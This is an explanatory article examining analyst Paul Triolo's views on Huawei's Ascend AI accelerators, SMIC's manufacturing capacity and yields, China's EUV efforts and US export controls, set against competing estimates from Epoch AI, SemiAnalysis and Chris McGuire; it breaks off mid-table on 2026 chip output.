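# Paul Triolo's assessment of Huawei Ascend and China's domestic AI accelerators

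## Paul Triolo, Huawei's chips and how an AI accelerator is made

Paul Triolo is a technology policy analyst who has written since 2021 about how China's semiconductor industry responds to US export controls. Much of his recent work concerns AI accelerators, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. The leading supplier is the American company Nvidia, and the US government limits which Nvidia products Chinese customers may buy. China's main alternative is Ascend, a line of accelerators from Huawei, the Shenzhen company better known abroad for phones and telecoms equipment.

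Triolo has a degree in electrical engineering and began his career at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. According to the biography published by his employer, DGA Group (*Paul Triolo*), he then spent more than 25 years in the US government analysing China's rise as a technology power, and later founded the geotechnology practice at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He is now a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, which advises companies on political and regulatory matters, and an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He also writes a newsletter, AIStackDecrypted. According to The Wire China's profile of him, his firm's clients include semiconductor companies, and some companies in that industry would sell more in China under looser export controls. That is relevant when weighing his views, but it doesn't show whether any particular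 claim of his is right.

He sets out his views at greatest length in four articles for American Affairs, a US policy journal. *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* came out in spring 2021. *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* followed in February 2024, some months after Huawei surprised Washington with the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* came out in November 2024, and *Innovation under Pressure* in February 2026.

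The articles draw on conversations with people in the industry, most of whom Triolo does not name. In *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, a summary of the February 2024 article for the think tank CSIS, he said he had deliberately left out details of his sourcing and had written from the global industry's viewpoint because most accounts took Washington's. The industry has become more secretive since then, and in 2024 China's semiconductor trade association warned its members to watch what they told outsiders. These conversations let Triolo report things that no public document records, such as how Chinese chip companies compete for factory time, but others have little means of checking them.

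### From a design to a working cluster

An accelerator begins as a design. Engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and a company needs a large, expensive team of them before it has anything to sell. In a mid-2026 podcast interview with Grace Shao, *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, Triolo said that the computer maker Lenovo considered designing its own chips but decided it would cost too much. Huawei spent about ten years building its design arm, HiSilicon, which also learned a good deal about manufacturing by working with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

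TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest Chinese foundry is SMIC. A foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds up the circuits in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, then etches away or adds material where the light fell. Finally, it cuts the wafer into dies, the separate pieces of silicon that go into products.

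The wavelength of the light used to print a chip's circuits largely determines how small they can be. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC ordered one, but the Dutch government withdrew the export licence under US pressure, Triolo told Shao. SMIC has had to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm.

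Foundries can push DUV machines further by multipatterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes. If a machine cannot print lines closer together than 80 nm but the design needs them 40 nm apart, the foundry can print every other line, then shift the pattern and print the rest in the gaps. Or it can print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and strip away the originals, leaving two fine lines in place of each thick one. Repeating this second method gives quadruple patterning, which helped SMIC reach its 7 nm-class process. The "7 nm" refers to a generation of manufacturing and is no longer the size of any part of the chip. Every extra pass takes time on costly machines, and a slight misalignment between passes can spoil the die. Triolo said TSMC also used some of these techniques but moved to EUV once it could, because EUV was faster and more of the chips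 worked.

The share of dies that work is the yield, and it depends heavily on size. Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, and a large die offers them a bigger target. If *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die, the chance that a die escapes them all is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

so that yield falls exponentially as dies grow. Take 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen purely for illustration. About 82% of dies of 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor, would come out clean. At 400 mm² the share is 45%, and at 665 mm² it is 26%. Those two larger areas are about the sizes of the dies in Huawei's newest accelerator and its predecessor, according to a 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Large dies suffer twice over, since fewer of them fit on a wafer to begin with. Ignoring waste around the edge, one wafer would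 give about 79 good dies at 400 mm² and only 28 at 665 mm². Real yields can beat the formula, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, but the penalty for size remains.

Triolo told Shao that over 90% of phone chips are usable and that the figure for accelerators is much lower, which he attributed to their complexity and density. The area of the chips probably matters more than their density, because SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and accelerators on the same class of process. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also says it is hard to get good yields from dies as large as Ascend's.

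A good processor die still needs fast memory, because it must repeatedly fetch an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. If they arrive slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. The stacks sit beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. A single logic die (the part that does the computing) cannot be larger than about 850 mm², so designers use the same arrangement to put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Packaging can also fail, which can waste the good dies already inside.

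Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of accelerators working on the same job and constantly exchanging results, so the network between them matters almost as much as the processors. Nvidia sells a rack that links 72 GPUs closely enough to share work at high speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend processors across 16 racks, using more processors to make up for the lower performance of each one.

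Finally, an accelerator needs software. Programmers rarely write instructions for it directly and instead rely on a layer of tools and ready-made routines, such as Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. Developers have been building on CUDA for nearly two decades, and code tuned for it can run slowly on other hardware, or not at all, until somebody reworks it. In November 2024, Triolo said Huawei was struggling to create a good environment for developers and was short of software engineers.

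### The Ascend line and its Chinese rivals

Huawei launched the Ascend 910, its first processor for training large models, in August 2019, and TSMC manufactured it. A year later Huawei lost access to TSMC and turned to SMIC, which made the successor, the 910B. That chip was on the market by 2023.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025, holds two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the logic dies came from TSMC and the HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that Huawei was getting TSMC wafers through Sophgo, another Chinese design company, but judged the quantity small compared with SMIC's output of the 910B. The foreign share seems to have been much larger for the 910C, so sales of that chip are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

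The current generation, the Ascend 950, has two dies of only about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably kept them small to improve yield, now that it depends far more on SMIC. The chip comes in two versions with the same logic die and different memory. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth, probably because Huawei could not get enough HBM and used a slower type. Huawei intends it for prefill, when a model reads the prompt all at once, which needs more arithmetic than memory traffic. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, has faster memory for decode, when the model writes its answer piece by piece and rereads its weights at each step.

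Huawei's roadmap continues with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each intended to double the performance of the one before. Epoch AI expects SMIC's manufacturing process to contribute little of that gain. The 960 stays on the same process as the 950, and the next process would fit only about 20% more transistors into a given area. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

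Huawei is the largest of many Chinese companies that design AI accelerators. Cambricon makes one that is popular with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Enflame, Iluvatar and Sophgo also design their own, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD founded some of these start-ups. Moore Threads and MetaX listed their shares in late 2025 and Biren in early 2026, which gave them money to hire more engineers. Among the internet companies, Baidu has a chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, and Alibaba and Tencent design chips for their own data centres. Triolo has changed his mind about Baidu and Alibaba. In November 2024 he doubted that they had enough experienced people to offer a realistic alternative to Nvidia, but by mid-2026 he described both, along with Tencent, as well ahead of newcomers such as the AI developer DeepSeek. Nearly all these companies want the same scarce production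 lines at SMIC.

### The export controls

They depend on SMIC because of a series of decisions in Washington, most of them by the US Commerce Department.

- May 2019: Commerce puts Huawei on its Entity List, so that American companies need a licence to supply it.
- August 2020: Commerce tightens a rule on foreign goods that depend on US technology, and TSMC has to stop making Huawei's chips.
- October 2022: Commerce restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It also limits the help that Americans may give to advanced Chinese chip factories.
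- October 2023: Commerce tightens these rules and catches the slower GPUs that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: Commerce restricts sales of HBM to China. Huawei had already built up a stockpile from South Korean suppliers.
- January 2026: Commerce begins to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, and for similar chips, case by case.

The January 2026 rule went in the other direction. It followed an announcement by President Trump the month before, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which Nvidia has since replaced twice, but it is still a strong chip by Chinese standards.

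Few H200s have arrived. The bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records that a House committee released in November are marked "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had since received about 10,000 H200s each.

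By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping again. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the latest quarter and had left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, that revenue corresponds to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, around a tenth of the number the bureau had approved.

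Chinese companies have other routes to Nvidia's hardware. Triolo listed several in November 2024: old stockpiles, chips that middlemen divert to China, and rented time on other companies' machines. Beijing controls none of these sources, and Washington could close some of them, which is why there is interest in what China can make for itself. Informed people disagree sharply about whether China can supply enough computing power for frontier AI without Nvidia. Triolo wrote in February 2026 that the US strategy of blocking key technologies had failed, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The answer depends on how many accelerators Chinese factories can make and how much useful work each one does.

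## Triolo's case, and the case that export controls keep China years behind

Triolo's argument is mostly about the machines that make chips. He writes in *Innovation under Pressure* that before October 2022, Chinese chipmakers were reluctant to buy these machines from Chinese suppliers. Foreign machines were better, and a chipmaker that installs an unproven one risks spoiling wafers while its engineers learn to use it. This reluctance made it hard for Chinese toolmakers to get the time in working factories that they needed to improve.

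The export controls pushed Chinese memory makers towards domestic toolmakers by cutting off the alternatives. YMTC lost access to American tools in 2022, and CXMT, which makes DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks, lost it in January 2025. Both turned to Chinese suppliers, above all AMEC, which specialises in etching tools, and Naura, which sells tools for etching, cleaning and depositing thin films. By the end of 2024 AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etch chambers, and YMTC now has a flash memory line that uses only Chinese tools. One insider told Triolo that the changeover was the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Triolo thinks AMEC and Naura have moved on from copying foreign machines to improving their own designs.

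Memory is somewhat easier to make than processors, so Triolo expects tools that prove themselves in memory factories to move into processor factories. This has already begun in etching and deposition, and Chinese factories use Naura's machines for multipatterning. Lithography will probably benefit less, because flash memory gets its density from stacking many layers and etching deep holes through them. That work gives a company like AMEC excellent practice but gives lithography companies rather little.

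Beijing is pushing in the same direction. In late 2025, according to Triolo's sources, officials began telling chipmakers that Chinese tools should make up at least half of the equipment in new production lines. They probably never put the guidance in writing. They usually reject plans that fall short, but they apply the rule mainly to older generations of chips. They give advanced factories considerable leeway because there may not be enough suitable Chinese tools, so the target is weak evidence about the lines that make Ascend processors. The target also treats all tools the same, so a factory could meet it with Chinese etching machines while buying all its lithography machines from ASML. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts planned Chinese output of DUV machines at five a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

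Triolo concludes that the US strategy of "choke points", withholding the few technologies China could not replace, has failed. He rejects the common view that China's chip industry was always going to pursue self-reliance. YMTC's history supports his view, since the company began removing American tools only after Washington cut it off. But the controls can speed up China's toolmakers and hold back its AI chips at the same time. Without the controls, AMEC would probably be smaller, and Huawei would probably still be buying its processors from TSMC. Triolo's evidence on tools therefore doesn't show that the strategy failed. He would need to show that Chinese companies have, or soon will have, about as much computing power as they would have had without it.

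In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026, Triolo also objects that the controls have hurt the United States. He argues that American toolmakers have lost sales that would have paid for research, and that they know much less about Chinese factories now that their engineers have had to leave. He asks what the controls have slowed and says that former officials have no clear answer. He would still keep controls on technology at the real frontier, with thresholds that officials update regularly. He thinks Washington could slow Chinese toolmakers only by letting American ones sell to China again. Washington has not settled on a direction. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and considers a middle path more likely.

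### How Triolo's view changed

In November 2024, in *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, Triolo wrote that China's chip industry was "unlikely to 'catch up'" with the rest of the world, because of the controls and the difficulty of the technology. In February 2026 he declared the choke-point strategy a failure. The two statements are compatible, because in 2024 he was asking whether China would draw level with the leaders, and in 2026 whether the controls had stopped it from replacing foreign technology.

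Triolo still doesn't say that China has caught up. He writes that the day when Chinese companies are free of US technology is "still quite distant" and that 2026 would probably not be the year they moved away from Nvidia and CUDA. He mentions SMIC's low yields on Ascend dies and says that companies near the leading edge still design their chips with Western software. He adds that nobody had yet taken apart a Chinese product and clearly identified a 5 nm-class chip that SMIC had made at commercial scale. A defender of the controls could agree with all of this. The article's details are much more cautious than the word "failed" suggests.

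The effort behind the industry had changed most. Triolo now divides the industry into a complex led by SMIC, the established foundry, and a newer one led by Huawei and built around Huawei's own factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan. Some 2,000 companies belong to Huawei's wider network, including the state-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees chip policy, supports the network. The arrangement causes friction because Huawei hires engineers away from other companies and the central government has pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity. Triolo's most ambitious forecasts concern what the Huawei-led complex might do with EUV.

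### The EUV forecasts

EUV would let Chinese factories avoid much of their multipatterning, but the machines are very hard to build. The first difficulty is producing the light. Chinese teams are mainly following ASML's method, in which a laser turns molten tin into a plasma that gives off EUV. Lenses absorb EUV, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum, and debris from the tin dirties the mirrors. A factory also needs nearly flawless masks and new light-sensitive coatings. Triolo found no public sign of a Chinese company with a proven machine for writing the most advanced masks.

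In November 2024 he reported that industry observers believed a prototype light source was already being tested. If the rest of the machine were completed, trial production could begin in 2026 and high-volume production in 2027, with chips for Huawei's phones among the first products. He urged caution about all of these claims. By February 2026 his forecast was less ambitious. In the best case he described in *Innovation under Pressure*, engineers would spend 2026 testing and stabilising the process, and the Huawei-led complex would make limited volumes of chips in 2027.

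The same article gives three scenarios for 2029–2030. In the one Triolo considers most consistent with Huawei's current plans, EUV is not ready for production by 2030, and Huawei relies on DUV, better packaging and larger clusters. In a more optimistic scenario, EUV works around 2030 for selected layers on pilot lines. In the third, serious setbacks delay EUV until well after 2030. All three are slower than his own best case, in which EUV chips would have been in production for two or three years by then. He seems to consider 2027 possible but 2030 or later probable.

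News since then fits the slower scenarios. In August 2026 James described an EUV prototype that had not yet made a chip. In October Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was working on its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt light source that is three to five years from mass production (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade, and one suspected that China was publicising prototypes to get the restrictions lifted. None of these reports points to trial production in 2026, though Triolo's best case remains possible because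 a start-up's light source is a poor guide to the secretive Huawei-led project.

ASML's history suggests an even longer wait. It shipped its first EUV tool in 2006, but commercial chip production with its EUV machines began only in 2019. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use that record as a baseline in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* and predict commercial EUV in China in the late 2030s. One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, and Chinese engineers have advantages that ASML lacked, including a proven design to follow and, according to a Reuters report that Triolo discusses, former ASML staff. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to have pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030, which is close to Triolo's pilot-line scenario.

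Triolo's forecast on DUV has held up better. He thought China might be mass-producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer, by mid-to-late 2027. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that production had started by July 2026 and limited commercial use was approaching. But five machines a year is well short of mass production. Low and colleagues take the mid-2030s as their starting point for large-scale use of Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips.

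### Why the gap can widen while China progresses

Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, made the opposing case for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, in December 2025. He argues that total computing power decides the contest, and that Nvidia is adding to it much faster than Huawei. A company's output of computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each, so

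Huawei's output ÷ Nvidia's output = (ratio of chips made) × (ratio of performance per chip)

McGuire estimates from the two companies' roadmaps that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. If Nvidia doubled its chip production over those two years, Huawei would have to increase its own almost sevenfold just to maintain its position relative to Nvidia.

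Nvidia and Huawei are both fitting more silicon into each package, and both plan to stack layers of logic. According to Epoch AI, the gap between them grows because Nvidia's transistors are about twice as dense and Nvidia expects to start stacking two years before Huawei does so in the Ascend line. Nvidia's transistors are denser because TSMC has EUV machines and SMIC does not. Because the two advantages multiply, Nvidia's chips could hold nearly four times as many transistors as Huawei's in the same area in 2028.

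McGuire's best evidence that the controls are responsible is Huawei's record. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he said that in 2019 Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. Huawei could evidently design a leading chip, but in 2020 it lost access to TSMC's factories. McGuire agrees that Chinese companies are very good at replacing foreign suppliers, but he thinks chips will be the hardest case because the chipmaking machines they cannot buy are the most complicated machines ever built.

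Triolo responds to this kind of analysis by arguing that comparing individual processors is misleading, and he criticises Lennart Heim, formerly of the research organisation RAND, for doing so. He would instead run the same job on whole systems and measure the speed, energy and cost. This is a fair objection to ranking chips, but it does little to weaken McGuire's argument. When McGuire and his colleagues worked on the question in government, they assumed that Huawei could link its chips without any loss of performance, so better clusters would not change the total.

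The opposing case is weaker on how much computing power China needs. Nvidia supplies customers worldwide, and a Chinese developer could train a competitive model with a small fraction of what Nvidia sells. McGuire concedes that Huawei might support one serious AI company in the Chinese market, but adds that needs are rising quickly. The computing power used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a supply that is adequate today will soon be too small.

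Epoch AI has also changed its assessment. In its newsletter *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese chips had narrowed the gap in raw performance from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. A year later Epoch AI put the gap at about sevenfold and expected it to widen. Some of the difference arises because the earlier comparison used 16-bit arithmetic and the later one 4-bit. Huawei had also released its roadmap in the meantime, and by McGuire's measure the Ascend 950 is less powerful than the 910C.

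### How many years behind?

Estimates of China's lag in years often measure different things. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and SMIC still uses a 7 nm-class process, but counting SMIC as eight years behind overstates its lag in manufacturing. SMIC's N+3 is denser than its earlier 7 nm-class process and may come close to a later TSMC generation. A 2024 teardown that Triolo cites put SMIC only three years behind TSMC. The lag in lithography machines is longer. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

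Estimates of how far China trails on a single accelerator range from three to five years. According to Triolo, who disputes the figure, Heim told US officials in early 2026 that China was about three years behind. Epoch AI estimates three to four years. McGuire told ChinaTalk the gap was five years, because he doesn't expect Huawei to match Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, until the end of 2027.

Total computing power is a ratio and has no natural translation into years. To get one, ask how long ago the leader was producing what the follower produces now. If the leader makes *R* times as much and its output grows *g*-fold each year, the lag is

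*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. That puts Huawei 4.6 years behind if Nvidia's output doubles every year, or 2.9 years behind if it triples. Because the same shortfall equals fewer years when the leader grows faster, the gap in output can widen even while the lag stays at three or four years.

Triolo points to the steady stream of strong Chinese AI models as a sign that the controls have not slowed China much. But Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The quality of Chinese models reflects their developers' skill and access to Nvidia's chips, so it is weak evidence about Ascend. China can be close behind in models even if it is far behind in chips, at least while its developers can still get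 foreign ones.

### The dispute over sources

Much of the disagreement depends on whose figures to believe. In a note to *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo writes that SemiAnalysis has an interest in showing that the controls work and therefore tends to play down Chinese capabilities. He says he will avoid its data. His one example is its claim that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. He says others have discredited this claim, but he cites no source.

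SemiAnalysis's published work doesn't fit the accusation well. In September 2025 it said SMIC had "more than enough capacity" to make meaningful volumes of Ascend chips and would soon stop being the bottleneck. In an analysis of the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone, it called the export controls "lackluster" and judged SMIC's process better than most people in the West realised. Someone who wants tighter controls has as much reason to exaggerate China's progress as to minimise it. By disregarding the firm, Triolo also goes without its detailed estimates of China's HBM production, and he offers no yearly figures of his own.

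He relies instead on unnamed industry contacts, five of whom reviewed the 2026 article before it came out. These contacts have disputed some favorable claims about Chinese firms. They told him that a report of a $5.7 billion ByteDance order for Ascend chips was false, and one executive called SiCarrier's claims about its orders "wildly exaggerated". But they were also the source of his EUV forecasts, and in 2024 some of them thought trial production could start as early as 2025. Readers can't tell whether the contacts who were wrong about that also supplied his best case for 2027.

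McGuire also complains about industry sources. He told ChinaTalk that American companies gained a reason to exaggerate how good China's best chips were once Washington began to allow sales of chips only slightly better than those. McGuire has a stake too, having worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. The analysts on his side are not fully independent of one another. Epoch AI takes its HBM estimates from SemiAnalysis, and Hamish Low, who co-wrote the lithography forecast, gave feedback on Epoch AI's report. Epoch AI publishes its model and inputs, so a reader who shares Triolo's distrust of SemiAnalysis can enter different HBM figures and see how much the estimate of Huawei's output changes.

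## How many AI chips China can make

SMIC makes its most advanced chips at two factories in Shanghai. In *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo estimated that the company had enough ASML lithography machines to process about 35,000 wafers a month at each, or 70,000 in all. With new lines at Huawei and at Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, he thought China's total could approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative.

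The two estimates for SMIC are only about a year apart, which is surprising given Triolo's low opinion of SemiAnalysis. Both cover all the chips SMIC makes at 7 nm and below, including phone processors. The other 30,000 wafers in Triolo's national total are much less certain, because they depend on factories that had not yet made advanced chips in volume.

In mid-2026 Triolo went further, saying in *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei* that SMIC might double its advanced capacity over the next six months. He gave no starting figure, but doubling from 45,000 wafers would give 90,000 and doubling from 70,000 would give 140,000, both more than SemiAnalysis expected for 2027. His six months run to about the end of 2026, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

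### How many dies work

Triolo's reports on yield are hard to reconcile. In November 2024, in *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, he wrote that the yield of the Ascend 910B had probably risen from about 20% that summer to about 40% in October. At 40%, Huawei could make roughly a million Ascend chips a year. In February 2026 he reported that SMIC was getting a single-digit number of good Ascend dies from each wafer of about sixty, a yield of at most about 15%. A larger die can't explain the drop, because the 910B and 910C use the same kind of die. Yet in the same article he used an estimate of thirty good dies per wafer, or 50%, from an analyst who posts on X as TP Huang.

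Triolo gave Shao a phone yield of over 90%, which is inconsistent with his figure of nine good Ascend dies out of 60 if random defects are the main problem. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor measures 137 mm². If 90% of dies that size are good, the exponential yield formula predicts that 60% of 665 mm² Ascend dies, or 36 out of 60, will be good. Working backwards from nine good Ascend dies gives a phone yield of only 68%. Large dies can also fail for other reasons, such as running too hot or too slowly, and SMIC may have improved between February and the summer.

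Huang's calculation, as Triolo presents it, multiplies 100,000 wafers by thirty good dies per wafer to get three million AI chips a year. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so this would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs. With nine good dies per wafer, it would be enough for 450,000.

But 100,000 wafers is Triolo's estimate of what China could process in a month. Three million dies a year would need only about 8,300 wafers a month, a twelfth of that capacity. Here is how many 910Cs Huawei could make in a year under each reading, before any losses in packaging:

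| Wafers used for Ascend | 9 good dies per wafer | 30 good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 a year | 450,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 a month | 5.4 million | 18 million |

Triolo calls three million AI chips the upper bound for Huawei and the smaller designers together, but adds that the number could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced machines for AI chips. The table suggests it would be at least several times higher. Three million is better read as a guess at how many AI chips SMIC would make if it used only a small part of its capacity for them.

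The smaller dies of the Ascend 950 change this arithmetic. If the number of defects per unit of area stays the same, the yield formula gives

new yield = (old yield)^(new area ÷ old area)

so a yield of 15% at 665 mm² becomes 0.15^(400/665), or about 32%, at 400 mm². More of the smaller dies fit on a wafer too, about 100 where there was room for sixty. Nine good dies become 32. Huang's thirty good dies per wafer, which looks optimistic for the 910C, is about what the formula predicts for the 950.

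SMIC may not get all of that gain. Epoch AI believes SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, a newer process with more demanding patterning and perhaps more defects, while Triolo says the chip uses the older N+2. Each smaller die also fits fewer circuits.

### What a teardown found

When Triolo wrote in February 2026, there were rumours in China that chips supposedly made with SMIC's N+3 process had really come from TSMC through intermediaries. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor that June resolved most of the doubts. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 108 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The Kirin's finest wires were 32.5 nm apart, compared with about 40 nm on N6, and the pattern suggested quadruple patterning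 with DUV machines.

The result supports Triolo's November 2024 prediction that N+3 could come close to N6 in density. It also supports his caution about the "5 nm" label used by some of the trade press, since Ahmad and Wagner class the process as a third generation of 7 nm. They concluded that achieving this density requires SMIC to use a more complicated and expensive process. But a phone processor of about 140 mm² is poor evidence about large dies, and the teardown did not measure how many chips SMIC had to discard.

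According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. This makes the extra capacity in Triolo's national total more plausible, though Hua Hong would still have to learn to run the processes well.

### Who gets the wafers

Huawei depends on SMIC for phone and server processors as well as Ascend. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis thought Ascend took a fairly small share of SMIC's advanced capacity, because the smaller phone processors were better business. According to Triolo, Huawei as a whole took the "lion's share" in 2024, but other customers' share has been growing. By late 2025, SMIC had agreed to reserve some capacity for Biren, MetaX, Enflame, Moore Threads and Sophgo, which cannot use TSMC because they are on the US Entity List. Triolo expected them to get more in 2026, when several had money from selling shares.

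The internet companies can pay even more. Triolo heard second-hand in China that SMIC had promised wafers to one start-up, then cut its allocation after a large internet company made a better offer. If Alibaba and Baidu have become serious chip designers, as he now believes, they also compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. TSMC still makes phone processors for Xiaomi, which is not on the US Entity List, and this reduces demand on SMIC somewhat.

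Counting only Huawei's Ascend chips leaves out part of China's output, though probably not a large part. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce.

### Dies from TSMC and Huawei's own factories

SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips contained about two million dies, which the TSMC stockpile alone could have supplied even if packaging ruined one die in five. SMIC also made Ascend dies in those years, but the shipment figures don't show whether Triolo's 2024 estimate of what it could produce was right.

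SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, so the Ascend 950 is a much better test of Chinese manufacturing. TSMC may still be helping Huawei unknowingly. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei has used shell companies to get server processors and network switches from TSMC, which would free capacity at SMIC for Ascend. Triolo also doesn't rule out that some Ascend dies still come from TSMC through such routes.

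Huawei hopes to eventually depend less on both foundries. According to Triolo, it has two factories in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan, with some ASML machines it bought in 2023 and 2024, probably in part through intermediaries. He expected the factories to struggle into 2026 to reach commercial yields even on a 14 nm process, but he thought one in Shenzhen would begin limited 7 nm production by late 2026, starting with the Ascend 950.

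SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about these factories than Triolo. It calculated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022, and cited reports that Huawei's factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Triolo had doubts about a similar Financial Times report, which said China aimed to triple its output of AI chips. He thought the output of Huawei's new factories was much harder to predict than that of SMIC, which has a track record. His caution seems right. Huawei's spending shows that it is serious, but a new factory can take years to get good yields from its equipment.

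### High-bandwidth memory

Every 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese buyers acquired 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and those controls taking full effect.

The main Chinese replacement is CXMT. It already makes ordinary DRAM in large quantities, but HBM is harder because faults accumulate as the stack gets taller. If each of eight dies had a 95% chance of surviving stacking, only 66% of the stacks would work. Triolo warns that forecasts often wrongly treat CXMT's wafer capacity as finished memory. He expected CXMT to produce mainly older types of HBM in 2026, with a limited amount of the newer HBM3.

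In the same article, he wrote that China's results in memory in 2026 were "likely to surprise". CXMT was planning to raise about $4.2 billion by listing its shares, and it was building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. But the plant was due to start production only in late 2026, and Triolo expected Chinese HBM output to rise seriously in early 2027, so any large surprise from the plant would come after 2026.

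Epoch AI agrees with Triolo that HBM holds Huawei back, and it tries to measure by how much. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. The 2026 estimate depends on where Huawei gets its memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
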